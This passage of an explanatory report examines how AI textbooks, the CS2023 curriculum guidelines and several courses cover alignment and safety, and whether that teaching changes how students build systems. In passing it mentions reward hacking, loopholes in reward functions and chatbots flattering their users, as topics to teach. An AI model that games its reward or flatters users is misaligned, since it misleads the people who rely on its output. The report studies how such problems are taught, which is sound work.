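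None of the 14 codes is for safety, but the introductions may still mention it. Malik and colleagues were looking for motivation, so they had no reason to record a warning unless it also encouraged people to study the subject. They merged anything new they found in the later books into an existing code. The code closest to safety is "field-wide problems", which includes bias but also reproducibility and the difficulty of turning people's unspoken knowledge into a form computers can use.

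A study of introductions can show what authors want beginners to notice first. It would cover Russell and Norvig's discussion of value alignment in chapter 1 and Murphy's page of caveats, but not Sutton and Barto's closing section, Goodfellow's pages on adversarial examples or Prince's chapter on ethics. Malik and colleagues also excluded commercial textbooks, including widely used ones, and anonymised the ten they studied, so readers can't compare the counts with the rest of each book.

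### What the curriculum guidelines recommend

Professional societies also influence what courses cover. About once a decade, they publish recommendations for computer science degrees. The latest, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), known as CS2023, comes from two general computing societies, ACM and IEEE-CS, and the main scientific society for AI, AAAI. It sets a core for every computer science student and a further core for those who study a particular area in depth.

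The 2013 curriculum guidelines included no AI in the part meant for all students. Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, report that the new core has 270 hours, of which 16 are on AI. Three of those 16 hours, or 1.1 per cent of the core, are for a new unit called "Applications and Societal Impact". Students who specialise in AI get three more hours.

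*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI section of ACM's CS2023, divides the unit's three-hour core into an application of AI, an outline of generative models, and an overview of societal impact. The overview covers six topics: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. If an instructor divides the time equally, the overview gets one hour and each of its topics gets ten minutes. The machine learning unit also covers some ethics, and CS2023 has a separate area on society and the profession.

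The list of AI topics does not include value alignment, reward hacking, distribution shift or existential risk. An instructor could still teach some of this material under the listed headings. The core includes "underspecified or ill-posed problems", where reward misspecification would fit well, and one suggested learning outcome is to describe ways generative models fail. But game theory and inverse reinforcement learning are optional, so students can complete both cores without the background they need for Russell and Norvig's assistance games. Norvig was on the committee that wrote the AI recommendations, so at least one member knew about the omitted problem.

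In the committee's sample AI course, four of the 38 hours (11 per cent) cover applications and societal impact. In its sample machine learning course, four of the 44 hours (9 per cent) do. These shares are higher than the 4.3 per cent of Russell and Norvig's fourth edition that covers alignment, control and ethics, but the comparison overstates the guidelines' coverage of those topics because the hours also include ordinary applications in fields such as medicine.

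ACM recommends spreading the societal material through the course rather than teaching it in a separate session. Eaton and Epstein argue that the same technique raises different issues in different uses, such as a language model writing dialogue for a video game and one summarising legal texts for a trial defence. This advice suits Poole and Mackworth's book, which has a social impact section in every chapter, better than Prince's, which has a single chapter at the end. The weakness of spreading the material out is that a lecturer who is running late can drop the last ten minutes of a lecture on decision trees, whereas a dedicated lecture has its own place on the schedule.

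The committee faced conflicting demands. When it asked AAAI's members for comments in October 2023, one called the draft "very archaic" and thought a student who followed it couldn't get a job in AI, according to ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023). Others thought it neglected classical methods or ethics. In response, the committee added hours on deep learning and on ethics. But small colleges needed a short core, and Eaton and Epstein concede that the result is "one-size-fits-none". The hours are meant as a minimum, so a department can spend a week on alignment if it wants to.

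### How long new material takes to arrive

Russell and Norvig's editions came out eight, six and eleven years apart. Sutton and Barto's two editions are twenty years apart, and the second appeared six years after they began work on it. The CS2023 committee intended its recommendations to last ten years, but large language models became widely used in the 18 months between its first draft and the final version. By February 2026, members of the task force were revisiting the recommendations in *Computer Science Curricula CS2023 Revisited in Light of Generative AI* (Kumar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026).

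The delays also add up, because a new edition has no effect on a course that keeps the old one. The third edition on Longwood's list dates from 2009. It predates RLHF by eight years and came out before Russell and Norvig stopped assuming that a machine knows its objective.

How much this matters depends on the material. The argument that people can't write down everything they want is as sound now as it was in 2020. But the fourth edition came out before ChatGPT, so an instructor who wants to explain how developers train chatbots on people's preferences, or why a chatbot might flatter its users, needs another source. ACM tells instructors to keep up with advances and decide which ones to teach. That is sensible, but it means coverage of safety depends on whether the instructor follows safety research.

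Free online revision shortens the delay before new material reaches a textbook. Jurafsky and Martin had a chapter on model alignment by August 2024, about two and a half years after OpenAI published InstructGPT. But a class needs a text that stays the same during the term, which brings back some of the delay. Students who use a fixed draft, such as the August 2024 one used at Edinburgh, don't get the section on safety and alignment that Jurafsky and Martin added in 2026.

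Authors also have to choose to revise the relevant pages, and Prince has hardly changed his ethics chapter. Revision can remove good material too. A student who downloads the current version of Murphy's overview can't tell from it that an earlier version contained a warning about RLHF and reward hacking.

### Whether the material changes what students do

Even a chapter that everyone reads may not change how students build systems. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how readers react to the passages they coded or whether those passages work, and page counts don't show this either.

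*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) studied the syllabi, assignments and other materials of six courses in depth. All six covered harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses, but only some connected the harms to particular choices about data or design. Courses with more social criticism often discussed a harm without fully explaining the mechanism behind it.

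Zare and colleagues selected courses that covered societal impacts, so their results can't show how common such coverage is. They also note that public materials may not reflect what happens in class. The gap they describe still matters for alignment, because a student may learn that experts worry about misaligned AI but be unable to find the loophole in a reward function.

Interactive exercises may help with this. *AI Toolkit* (Ho, McErlean and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of notebooks that let beginners run and change AI programs. In one, students train a small network to recognise digits and then show it a checkerboard, which it may label as a digit. When they add random images to the training data, the network usually learns to reject the checkerboard. Many users start out expecting a network to classify every image correctly, and the exercise shows them that it can fail on inputs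 unlike its training data.

Ho and colleagues tried the notebooks with 17 people, in sessions of up to an hour. In a survey afterwards, 87 per cent agreed that they understood a topic better. This is encouraging, but the participants judged their own understanding and there was no comparison group, so the result doesn't show whether reading a textbook would have worked as well. It also doesn't show whether anyone would later build a safer system.

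A better test of the textbooks would be fairly easy to run. An instructor could randomly assign half of a reinforcement learning class to read Sutton and Barto's section on designing rewards, and the other half to read a different passage of the same length from chapter 17. A month later, every student would write a reward function for a delivery robot, and a marker who didn't know which passage each student had read would look for ways to exploit it. If both groups left the same loopholes, more pages of the same kind would be unlikely to help.
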